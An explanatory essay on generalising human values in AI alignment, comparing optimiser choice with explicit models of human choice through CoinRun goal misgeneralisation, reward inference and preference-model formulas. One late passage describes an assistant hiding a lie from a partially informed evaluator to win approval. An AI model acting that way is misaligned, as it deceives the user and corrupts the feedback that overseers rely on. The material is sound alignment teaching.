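# Optimisation methods versus explicit human modelling for generalising human values

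## What it means to generalise human values beyond the training data

Value generalisation means extending values learned in familiar situations to new ones in a way that people would endorse. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend. An AI system learns what people want from a limited set of ratings, choices and demonstrations, and then encounters cases that the set does not include. Some researchers expect better general-purpose machine learning to improve value generalisation, much as it improved image recognition. Others think the system needs an explicit account of how the people it serves make choices, or of how they extend their own ideas to new cases.

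### An assistant trained on approvals

Suppose an assistant handles one person's email, calendar and errands. For a year it has proposed actions, and the user has approved or rejected each one. That record is the training data. The assistant's model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable weights. It takes a description of a proposed action and outputs a probability p that the user will approve it.

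Training needs a measure of how badly the network fits the record. For a proposal the user approved, the usual measure is −log p; for a rejected one it is −log(1 − p), so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. The average over the record is the loss, and the objective is to make it small. (A game-playing agent has a reward to raise instead.) The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights:

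new weights = old weights − η × P × gradient

Here η is a small step size and P is a matrix that rescales the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and doesn't use P. Adam, a common alternative, in effect gives each weight its own step size based on the size of its recent gradients.

Now the user gives the assistant access to a bank account, and other people's assistants start writing to it. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. The record is far from enough to determine what the assistant should do in these new situations. If ten yes-or-no questions describe any proposal (does it cost money, does it involve family, and so on), there are 1,024 kinds of proposal. A year's record that covers 200 of them has no examples of the other 824. The number of approval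 rules that fit the whole record without error is then 2 to the power 824, which has 249 digits.

Most of those rules are silly, but the plausible ones cause problems. Perhaps the user approved every proposal that saved time and rejected the rest, and no proposal that year involved a lie. "Approve what saves time" and "approve what saves time honestly" then lead to the same decision in every recorded case. They lead to different decisions when the assistant could get an earlier dentist's appointment by falsely claiming that the user has a toothache. Saving time is a spurious feature here, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere.

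Training nevertheless ends with one rule. A training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well is called its implicit bias. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a forum post about the work of an alignment researcher, illustrates one source of this bias with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. According to the post, dropout helps because it pushes the network towards smooth boundaries between categories, and engineers already know that the boundaries they want are usually smooth. Dropout therefore adds human knowledge that the data lacked. A commenter replied that such knowledge can also come from other data, through transfer learning (reusing what a network learned on a different task), and that children need far fewer examples than machines do.

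### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration that a competent system can learn the wrong rule comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Their agent learned by reinforcement, or trial and error, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places and tested the agent without further training.

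The agent still played well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, after a distribution shift, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Two reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the right, agreed on every training level, and at test the agent behaved as if it were maximising the wrong one.

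Scores alone can hide this. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, their standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which sounds like partial success. But a crude baseline that only ever moved or jumped rightwards got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The remaining 3.63 points could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Its behaviour points the same way: in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (These percentages do not compare directly with the 2021 results, for which Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline.)

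Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere. The easiest remedy in CoinRun was therefore to vary the training data, which required neither a new optimiser nor a model of people. But someone had to know in advance to vary the coin's position, and the assistant's user has no such list of the ways in which saving time and honesty might conflict.

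The agents learned to pursue a coin rather than a human value, and they were small networks that each took about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Their failure rates are therefore no evidence about a language model trained on a great deal of text about people. Even so, a correct reward and a capable agent are together not enough to guarantee that the intended goal generalises. Langosco and colleagues also used Adam throughout, so we don't know whether agents trained with another optimiser would have pursued the coin.

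### Why values are a harder target than facts

If the assistant predicts that a train leaves at 9:10 and it leaves at 9:02, the error is observable. A system that models the world can also drop a concept that is no longer useful, as chemists dropped phlogiston. An assistant instructed to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering in this way. A better theory of brains might not use the word "suffering", but the assistant would still need to work out whether the instruction covers, perhaps, insects or a simulated mind. Measurements of an insect's nervous system are relevant to that question. But two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the result counts as the kind of suffering they meant, and no further observation would require either of them to change their mind.

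Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues illustrates this problem on a small scale. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way). As the researchers note, this was a mistake only if the designers had meant lines rather than yellow things. In the coin experiment, the intention was clear beforehand. Disputed extensions of a value are more like the gem experiment, because somebody still has to decide what the earlier examples were examples of.

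We can check value learning by asking people, but this check is weak. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* predicts that people who agree on all the everyday cases will reach very different conclusions about trolley problems and visions of utopia.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

An assistant might accurately predict that its user would object to the invented toothache, and invent it anyway. Training can make an AI better at predicting a person's verdict without connecting those predictions to how it chooses actions. According to the forum post, an AI has to predict what people do, identify the part of its predictions that amounts to human values, and use that part to make plans.

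CoinRun offers a loose analogy for the gap between knowing human values and acting on them. The training method uses two components, an actor that picks moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images and found that its estimates were highest near the end wall, with no discernible difference whether or not the coin was present. They then made the wall permeable. The actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. Neither component had learned to track the coin, so the system was not ignoring a goal it knew to be right, but the result does show that a system's estimate of what is good need not steer its actions. For the same reason, an ethics questionnaire tests what a language model knows about values, but finding out whether it acts on them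 requires observing its behaviour.

### Three things people mean by better optimisation

An optimiser is usually called better if it reaches low loss in fewer steps or with less computing. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) traces this emphasis on speed to convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl and any sound optimiser reaches the bottom, so optimisers differ only in pace. Speed alone cannot help the assistant choose between "saves time" and "saves time honestly", because both rules fit the record perfectly. It may help indirectly, since faster training leaves more computing for extra data and larger networks.

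A neural network's loss, however, has many valleys, so one optimiser can be better than another by ending in a better valley at the same loss. Pascanu and colleagues argue that different optimisers take different paths to solutions that differ in kind, and that researchers should design optimisers with this in mind. One existing example is SAM, which seeks flat regions of the loss to improve generalisation rather than speed. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial time series the optimiser determined which near-optimal function training selected, even where the test losses were statistically indistinguishable. The assistant's problem has the same form. But share prices are very different from values, and a different solution may be a worse one.

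People also speak of better optimisation when they have changed the objective. Regularised training adds a penalty or a handicap, such as dropout. Robust training optimises for the worst situations instead of the average, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can matter for goals. In its example, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese usually lies in one corner. Let α be the share of training mazes in which heading for the corner can fail to get the cheese, scale returns to run from 0 to 1, and let training stop anywhere within ε of the best average return. A mouse that always heads for the corner, and does everything right in the other mazes, loses at most α on average, so training can end with this mouse if α is no greater than ε. If the mouse is then moved to a setting where heading for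 the corner can lose it more than C in a share β of the mazes, its average return can fall short of the best by more than βC.

The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. Regret is the gap between the return a policy gets and the best return possible in that maze, and an adversary picks the mazes that make the gap largest. If training comes within ε of the best possible result against this adversary, the mouse will be within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available mazes. The proof assumes that training can reach the mazes that would expose a wrong goal, and that the reward in those mazes is correct. Both assumptions are reasonable for cheese, but for human values the second is close to the original problem, because someone has to supply the correct verdict on the strange cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases.

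### Two things people mean by human modelling

One kind of human model describes how choices arise from preferences, beliefs and errors. Suppose a user approved forty proposals in two minutes late on a Friday. Read literally, each approval is a preference, but a model that accounts for haste would treat the approvals as weak evidence and might infer little more than that the user wanted to finish work. Inferring what people want from their behaviour is called reward inference, and its accuracy is limited by the model of behaviour it relies on. A mismatch between that model and how people really behave is called misspecification.

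The other kind is an account of how people extend their concepts. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong says some cases are easy, such as recognising that a car in a slightly different colour is still a car. In the hardest cases the whole picture of the world changes, which he calls model splintering, and it may be really unclear what to do. The user's rule "don't bother my family at weekends" is easy to apply to a new cousin, but harder to apply to a message from the software that runs her father's care home.

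Perfect knowledge of the user's haste would let us correct the record of her past approvals, but it wouldn't tell us how she would judge the 824 unseen kinds of proposal. That would take an account of how she extends her concepts to new cases. Even if that account were perfect, it would have to start from her existing concepts, which a careless record may misrepresent.

### What is in dispute

A commenter on *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* argues that learning human values is not a separate kind of learning, and that the same algorithms and tricks work whether or not the target is a value. On this view, general AI will need better generalisation anyway, so alignment can rely on it. The commenter adds that the generalisation does not need to be perfect, because a system could work out every reasonable reading of its data, construct cases where the readings differ,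 and ask about them.

The post's author does not oppose scale, and compares hand-built schemes for value learning to the hand-designed image features that large networks replaced. But the author replies that "generalise well" covers several tasks. One is predicting more answers of the kind already in the data. Another is learning to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary and then getting 33 right, which will probably need extra information or deliberate design. A third, harder task is learning better answers than a flawed teacher gave. This often takes a model of the teacher, which researchers usually wrote by hand at the time of the exchange. Progress on the first task does not necessarily bring progress on the others.

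The open question is whether general improvements, including optimisers that find different solutions and objectives that reward robustness, will generalise human values to new situations without any part designed around people. Those who doubt it disagree about whether the missing part is a model of human choice or a model of human concepts. Training speed is not at issue, and the author mentions optimisers in the strict sense only once, as something the commenter might have had in mind.

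The commenter's plan of asking people about contested cases needs no theory of the person as long as the answers are sound. The author thinks they often will not be, because people, too, are subject to distribution shift and say foolish things about very unfamiliar situations. The author therefore concludes that the AI should model the person who is answering.

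## The case for better optimisation

The argument for leaving values to general-purpose learning appears throughout the 2019 exchange between author and commenter under *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*. The technical case for optimisers comes from machine learning research.

### The exchange of 2019

The disagreement began with the author's claim that training an AI purely to predict people would not locate their values. The author argued that values exist at a narrow level of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics, and that a system scored only on prediction will drift towards lower-level descriptions. The commenter didn't see the problem, since people care about both biology (they want healthy bodies) and populations (they want many people to live happily). If an AI found a good way to express those values in lower-level terms, the commenter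 would call that a success.

The author replied with an example about health. With today's technology, wanting to be healthy and wanting to keep one's organs in a certain state lead to much the same choices. With better technology, someone who wants health might be glad to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to preserve those organs would refuse. The author therefore expected, by default, that an AI which divides up the world differently from people will also generalise differently.

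The commenter thought this argument proved too much. They quoted Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and pointed out that each human brain also develops its own internal representations, yet visitors to a foreign country can learn the local values reasonably well if they make an honest effort. The author suspected that such visitors succeed by learning which concepts the locals use. The author thought that someone who saw only a snippet of behaviour and couldn't talk to anyone would do much worse, and that many value-learning schemes put the AI in that position.

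Since each of these replies was about generalisation, the commenter asked what else remained of the problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued that deep networks still struggle beyond their training examples. The commenter expected that general AI would require fixing this, and so thought that complicated value-learning schemes designed to work around poor generalisation addressed a temporary problem. The commenter also repeated a point from the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, who says the field has worked on alignment for decades. On this view, object recognition systems learn human preferences about how to categorise images.

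The author answered that one could equally say an image classifier learns how humans behave when categorising images, and that learning human behaviour isn't enough for values. An AI that did exactly what a person would do or mark as correct would count as a failure. The commenter objected that if no human judgement is good enough to act on, people can't be trusted to build the AI either. The author replied, without being sure, that a faithful copy of a benevolent alignment researcher would probably just carry on working on alignment, which would leave the problem unsolved.

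The commenter's remaining argument was that nobody had yet needed special methods for learning human preferences. The author countered that inverse reinforcement learning, a form of reward inference, and some methods for imitating people do use a model of the person. This track record is also weaker than it looks, because it comes mostly from tasks where the whole aim is to match human labels.

The commenter conceded that progress in predicting familiar situations may not help in novel ones. The remaining claim is that general methods will learn to handle novel situations too, and that asking people questions can cover whatever those methods miss. This is a forecast, and neither side offered an experiment. The commenter also argued, fairly, that simple approaches tend to be robust, and that a field inclined to believe pessimistic claims on shaky grounds may neglect simple approaches that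 would work.

### How the optimisers differ

If general methods are to extend values correctly, something in them has to favour the right extension over the others that fit. The optimiser is one candidate. With w for the weights, g for the gradient and η again for the step size, gradient descent is

w ← w − ηg

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

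m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ are usually about 0.9 and 0.999, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero. Without the averaging and ε, m/√v becomes g/|g|, which is the sign of the gradient. This simplified Adam, called sign descent, moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide whether each weight goes up or down.

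Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole matrices of weights. It accumulates gradients G into a matrix M, and then uses the fact that any matrix factors as M = USVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and S holds the strength of M along each of them:

M ← μM + G

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

μ sets how much of the old M to keep. Dropping S makes Muon take equally large steps in all directions, even if M has strength 10 in one and 0.1 in another. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

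Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first climbs a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and then applies the gradient from up there to the original weights:

w′ = w + ρg(w) / ‖g(w)‖

w ← w − ηg(w′)

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards regions where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. It computes two gradients per step, so each step takes roughly twice as much compute. SAM is a borderline case between changing the optimiser and changing the objective, since it approximately minimises the worst loss among nearby weights instead of the loss at the current weights.

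Gradient descent, sign descent and Muon each take the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step size, but they measure size differently. Gradient descent uses ordinary length, so its step points directly opposite the gradient. Sign descent uses the largest change to any single weight, so it changes all weights by the same amount. Muon uses the largest factor by which the update to a weight matrix can stretch any input vector. Pascanu and colleagues infer from this that different optimisers have different implicit biases. The effect can be seen even in a very small example.

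### One data point and several perfect answers

The assistant in the earlier example might score proposals on two features, the benefit to the user, with weight a, and the time saved, with weight b. Its entire record is one approved proposal with benefit 2, time saved 1 and a target score of 1. The model's score for this proposal is 2a + b. The intended weights are (0.5, 0), because time saved is a spurious feature, but every pair with 2a + b = 1 fits the record perfectly.

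If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is (2a + b − 1) × (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero raises a twice as fast as b and stops at (0.4, 0.2). Sign descent raises both at the same rate and stops at (1/3, 1/3). Both solutions have zero loss, but neither is the intended answer.

The two sets of weights give different scores to a new proposal such as the invented toothache, which has benefit 0 and time saved 1. The intended score is 0, but gradient descent's weights give 0.2 and sign descent's give 0.33.

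Of all the perfect fits, (0.4, 0.2) has the smallest sum of squared weights, 0.20 against 0.25 for the intended pair, and (1/3, 1/3) has the smallest maximum weight, though nobody asked for either answer. For a linear model that starts from zero, gradient descent is always biased towards a small sum of squares, because each update is a combination of the training inputs, so it never moves the weights in a direction that those inputs do not constrain. In deep networks, the implicit bias is much harder to characterise.

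More sophisticated optimisers don't help here. With a single row of weights, Muon's step is the gradient scaled to a fixed length, so it follows the same line as gradient descent and ends at (0.4, 0.2) if its steps shrink towards the end. SAM's uphill step lies on that line too, and the loss is equally curved at every perfect fit, so no perfect fit is flatter than another. In a deep network, both could well end at a different point from gradient descent.

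One optimiser does reach (0.5, 0). It multiplies the gradient by the matrix P = diag(1, 0), which keeps the first entry and sets the second to zero, so b never changes. But whoever put the 0 in P already knew that time saved should not count.

The assistant can also get there by asking the user about the toothache, the case on which the two optimisers disagree. This is a small version of the commenter's plan. If the target for that case is 0, then b = 0 and a = 0.5 is the only perfect fit, and any optimiser that reaches zero loss will find it. But the forum author doubted that people's answers would be sound, and described a bad case in which the questions that leave the AI most uncertain are also the ones people find hardest, yet the AI still treats their answers as strong information.

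### Designing optimisers for the solutions they find

Pascanu and colleagues, who want researchers to choose these biases on purpose, start by distinguishing what a network can represent from what training can reach. Architecture and size limit which functions the network can represent, and the optimiser and data limit which of those training will find. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can in theory compute anything a computer can. But gradient descent may be unable to reach the weights for some of these computations, because the gradient nearly vanishes along the way. Similarly, a network might be able to represent the user's values accurately but be unable to learn them with a particular optimiser.

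The expectation that scale will fix generalisation may rest partly on the choice of optimiser. One explanation of why very large networks generalise well is that they have so many minima that one probably lies near the small starting weights, so training stops there while the weights are still small. Pascanu and colleagues point out that this depends on gradient descent taking small local steps. An algorithm that made large jumps would not get this benefit, however large the network.

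The choice of optimisation method could also matter when records are flawed. Pascanu and colleagues cite Amari and others, who argue that rescaling the gradient by curvature should help when labels are noisy, and that plain gradient descent should do better when they are clean. A year of approvals and rejections is certainly noisy, but noise in this sense means random error, which excludes systematic errors such as a user always approving too quickly on Fridays.

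The researchers' own examples are small, and they describe them as closer to thought experiments than to new methods. One example concerns forgetting. Plain gradient descent adjusts each weight as if the others were fixed, so it overshoots and then corrects itself. Shampoo, an optimiser whose matrix P also accounts for how weights interact, should waste less movement and therefore use less of the network for each task. The researchers trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW (a variant of Adam), and their internal representations took up fewer dimensions, even though all three optimisers started from identical weights.

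That could help an assistant that learned honesty early to stay honest when it later trains on banking tasks. But retaining a lesson is different from extending it to new situations, and scrambled digits are very different from both honesty and banking.

The other example gives up speed for a particular kind of solution. An earlier method called Power-propagation makes weights near zero hard to move, so training relies on a few large weights and engineers can delete most of the rest with little harm. Pascanu and colleagues argue that an optimiser can get the same effect with the matrix P = diag(|w|^β), where β is above zero. Each weight then moves in proportion to a power of its current size. Training becomes slower and needs careful tuning.

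They are less optimistic than the forum commenter about what will happen by default. They argue that ordinary end-to-end training does little to favour the algorithm for addition over a shortcut that works for the range of numbers in the data, and that more data won't fundamentally solve this. This is close to the forum author's point about learning to write 33 in binary, but they would put the deliberate design in the learning rule, with no reference to people.

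Pascanu and colleagues also consider the objection that changing the network could achieve anything an optimiser can, just as well. They don't dispute this, but reply that it is too late to change the architecture of a large pretrained model, while developers can still choose the optimiser for fine-tuning. This argument suits value learning, since developers commonly train language models on human preferences after the main training run.

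### Where the missing information comes from

The objection is that an optimiser cannot create knowledge. The forum author expressed it using the "no free lunch" theorems: training data do not determine how to generalise beyond them, so all the information that does must come from the model and the training procedure. The assistant's record left 824 kinds of proposal unseen, and for each one, exactly half of the rules that fit the record approve it. If all those rules were equally likely to be the user's, any optimiser would be right half the time on unseen proposals. Setting P to diag(1, 0) does better only because the person setting it has already supplied the answer.

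The best reply is that the rules are far from equally likely. Suppose the user's verdicts depend on only two of the ten yes-or-no questions. There are 45 pairs of questions and 16 possible rules for each pair, which makes at most 720 candidates. In the best case, ten well-chosen verdicts would identify the right one, whereas without the assumption the assistant would need an example of each of the 1,024 kinds. A bias towards simple rules can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed, and it can be stated without referring to people or values. Pascanu and colleagues add that some bias is unavoidable, so researchers may as well understand the biases they have.

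Optimisation can succeed even in the single-proposal example. If training uses Pascanu and colleagues' matrix with β = 1, starts both weights at 0.0001 (from exactly zero they would never move) and takes very small steps, it ends at about (0.496, 0.007). The toothache now scores 0.007, although nobody specified which feature to ignore.

Unfortunately, this depends on the numbers. Benefit scored 2 and time saved scored 1. If the scores had been reversed, the same procedure would have put nearly all the weight on time saved. Changing the units, for instance from hours to minutes, is enough to do that. What counts as simple depends on how the system describes the world, which is the worry behind the forum author's example about health.

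A bias towards simplicity can also select the wrong rule. "Approve what saves time" and "approve what saves time honestly" both fit the year's record, but the bias selects the first because it has one condition instead of two, and that rule permits the fake toothache.

A defender of general methods can answer that the system should look for structure shared across many tasks. Suppose the assistant also learned from fifty other jobs, and in most of them people objected to lies. A network that already represents honesty for those jobs can reuse that representation with little further training, and a learner with a prior that related tasks are similar will predict that honesty matters for appointments too. This is the most plausible form of the case, and it fits the commenter's remark that the missing knowledge could come through transfer learning (with pretraining on human text as the obvious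 source). On this account the information comes from the other jobs, and the optimiser helps if it leads the network to one shared representation of honesty instead of fifty separate shortcuts.

For the case to hold, there must be other data in which the relevant value varies, and the concept that training finds there must be close to the human one. People have long disputed the second condition. *Magical Categories*, an older essay, argues against the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who had told critics not to assume that an AI would be too weak to make distinctions that are trivial for humans. A distinction may be trivial for humans because of how they already see the world, and a learner that doesn't see the world that way won't necessarily find it easy.

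How hard such concepts are to learn looks like an empirical question, as someone suggested to Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), a writer on AI risk. His main worry was whether the disagreement could be tested before mistakes become critical. If simple learners go wrong, an optimist can say that more predictive power will fix the problem, but even if that is true, the fix may come too late. Successes on toy problems are no easier to interpret, since the weights (0.496, 0.007) look like a solution in one set of units but not in another.

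## The case for modelling how people choose

As a system gets better at predicting what its user will approve, it also gets better at predicting her mistakes. If it treats her approvals as her values, it will keep making those mistakes for her. Some researchers therefore use an explicit model of how people choose to infer values from behaviour.

### What goes into a choice

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A robot that imitates her will also buy the flashy packet, even though it can see both and she would presumably prefer the other.

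Lack of skill can mislead a system in the same way. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions people whose clumsy movements, as they steer a robot arm with unfamiliar controls, lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. The paper also lists biases from behavioural economics, such as short-sightedness and unwarranted optimism.

More data of the same kind doesn't help with errors like these. A thousand purchases would average out the occasional wrong packet picked at random, but if the shopper overlooks the dull packet every week, the extra purchases only make the robot more certain of the wrong conclusion.

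### Why infer a reward function

The oldest version of this approach is inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and finds a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation.

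Ng and Russell valued the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes. Suppose a commuter always takes the 9:10 train. A copy of her policy is useless once the railway cancels the 9:10. A system that has learned that she wants to arrive by ten, dislikes getting up early and doesn't mind changing trains can work out the best journey from any timetable. Hong and colleagues make the same case for inferring rewards instead of cloning behaviour, since we often don't know in advance where the system will have to act.

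This helps value generalisation, but only to a limited extent, because many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything explains all behaviour, since every action is then optimal. A person's demonstrations on the original CoinRun levels, for instance, would not have shown whether she wanted the coin or the right-hand end, and an inferred reward function would have carried that ambiguity into the new levels. The part of a task that depends on changed circumstances, such as a new timetable, transfers better.

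### Reward inference step by step

To infer a reward, a system first needs a human model. The most common one is the Boltzmann model, which makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × reward):

P(option) = exp(β × its reward) / (sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula by assuming that the person's choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average, and otherwise assuming as little as possible about her. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

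With two options, the formula gives the odds of choosing one over the other as exp(β × difference in reward). If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. At β = 1, A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. At β = 2, the same choices would imply a difference of only about 0.5. The choices determine only the product of β and the difference, so the modeller has to assume a scale.

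In the invented toothache example, suppose the assistant thinks its user is equally likely to want whatever saves time or whatever saves time honestly. It offers her a dentist's appointment on Tuesday, which requires the lie, or one on Thursday, which doesn't, and she picks Thursday. If only time matters to her, Tuesday is worth 2 and Thursday 1. If honesty matters as well, Tuesday is worth −1.

The assistant computes the likelihood of that choice under each hypothesis. At β = 1, the probability of picking Thursday is 27% for a user who cares only about time and 88% for a user who also cares about honesty. Using Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each likelihood by the hypothesis's prior probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This raises the probability that the user cares about honesty from 50% to 77%.

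Finally, the assistant uses what it has learned to plan. Suppose the only way to get a restaurant table is another lie. The lie is again worth 2 if only time matters and −1 if honesty matters, while doing nothing is worth 0. The expected reward of lying is 0.23 × 2 − 0.77 × 1, or about −0.3, so the assistant does nothing.

But perhaps she chose in a hurry late on a Friday, and the right β was 0.2. The likelihoods are then 45% and 60%, and the probability that honesty matters rises only to 57%. Lying about the table now has an expected reward of about 0.29, so the assistant lies. The same recorded choice leads to opposite behaviour because the human model is different.

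An exact update over all possible reward functions is usually intractable when those functions are realistic. Jeon and colleagues note that researchers either approximate the update or look for the single reward function that makes the observed choices most likely. Keeping only one function discards the uncertainty that the assistant used when it decided about the table.

The calculation also required that honesty be one of the candidate values and that one of the options involve a lie. The assistant had neither in its first year. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with a robot that crosses a room with a rug. When a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, the robot learns whether she minds it driving over the rug, but nothing about how much she cares about the goal.

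### The human model inside ordinary preference training

It might seem that a developer who trains a reward model (a network that scores outputs) on people's comparisons can do without any of this. But the standard way to train one uses the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann model for two options with β = 1. Training adjusts the network's scores r to minimise the average of −log P over the recorded comparisons, which is the same as finding the rewards that make those choices most likely. Training a reward model this way is reward inference, whether or not its developers think of it as such.

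*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward model, and extends it to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model, but it still assumes that a reward function explains people's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces both methods to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose.

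The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 73 to 27. No three scores can produce this pattern, since A would have to score higher than itself. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) presents a model that can represent such cycles, and reports that this model consistently beat Bradley-Terry reward models on benchmarks, including some based on real tasks. The benchmarks test whether a model predicts people's comparisons, so the results are evidence that the human model matters for prediction, but only indirect evidence that it matters for generalising values to new situations.

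The Boltzmann model also fails when options are nearly identical. If a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus the other half, and the bus company adds a blue bus on the same route, the model predicts she will take each a third of the time. But she would probably still take the train half the time.

So developers who rely on general methods plus human comparisons already use a human model. They can fairly reply that the model is very simple and has worked well enough to train useful products. The forum author's opponent had said that nobody yet needed special methods for learning preferences, which is nearly right if this formula is enough. But the formula uses the same β for every person and every question, so it treats approvals given on a Friday evening as being as reliable as any others.

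### Richer models of the person

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from choices between gambles, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than gains, and misjudge high and low probabilities. Suppose a user turns down an even chance of winning £60 or losing £40. The gamble is worth £10 on average, so the Boltzmann model can only treat her refusal as a mistake or as a sign that she cares about something besides money. If she counts losses double, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 80 = −10 to her, and we should expect her to refuse.

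Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) builds a value curve of this kind into the training of language models. It learns from single outputs marked good or bad, so it could use the assistant's approvals and rejections without pairing them. It is less clear how far the psychology applies here. A bad answer from a chatbot is a loss only in a loose sense, and people's aversion to losing money is weak evidence of how they weigh honesty against convenience.

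The usual model of how people compare two clips of behaviour assumes that they add up the reward in each. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge regret, or how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour. For example, a courier is ten minutes from a pharmacy and loses 1 point per minute until it arrives. In one clip it drives towards the pharmacy for three minutes, and in the other it drives away for three. Both clips add up to −3, so the usual model predicts an even split. But driving away leaves the courier thirteen minutes from the pharmacy, so the trip will take sixteen minutes in total, six more than necessary. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the clip where it drives towards the pharmacy more than 99% of the time.

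If people judge by regret but the system assumes they add up rewards, it will conclude that driving on that stretch of road is good in itself. That may be harmless while the route stays the same, but it could mislead the courier when the pharmacy moves.

Other models concern what the person believes. Leon Lang and colleagues study evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did and judge it by what they think happened. Suppose the assistant reports that it moved the appointment but leaves out its lie about the toothache. The earlier appointment is worth 1 to the user, a lie is worth −10, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant lied. She calculates an expected value of 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and approves, but the true value is −9. A system that assumes she saw everything will treat her approval as evidence that lying is fine, whereas one that models her beliefs will treat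 it as approval of the honest booking she thought she was getting. Modelling her beliefs requires knowing what she saw and what she would infer from it, and both are hard to find out.

Jeon and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but apply it to far more than explicit comparisons. Their framework needs a set of options the person could have chosen and a way to translate each option into robot behaviour. For example, when someone switches a robot off instead of letting it continue, the robot can compare stopping immediately with what it was about to do, and infer that its plan was probably bad. Even shoes lined up by the door are evidence of what people want, because somebody took the trouble to arrange them. The framework's main weakness is that the robot often has to guess the set of options, and it can guess wrong, as in the peanut shopper example.

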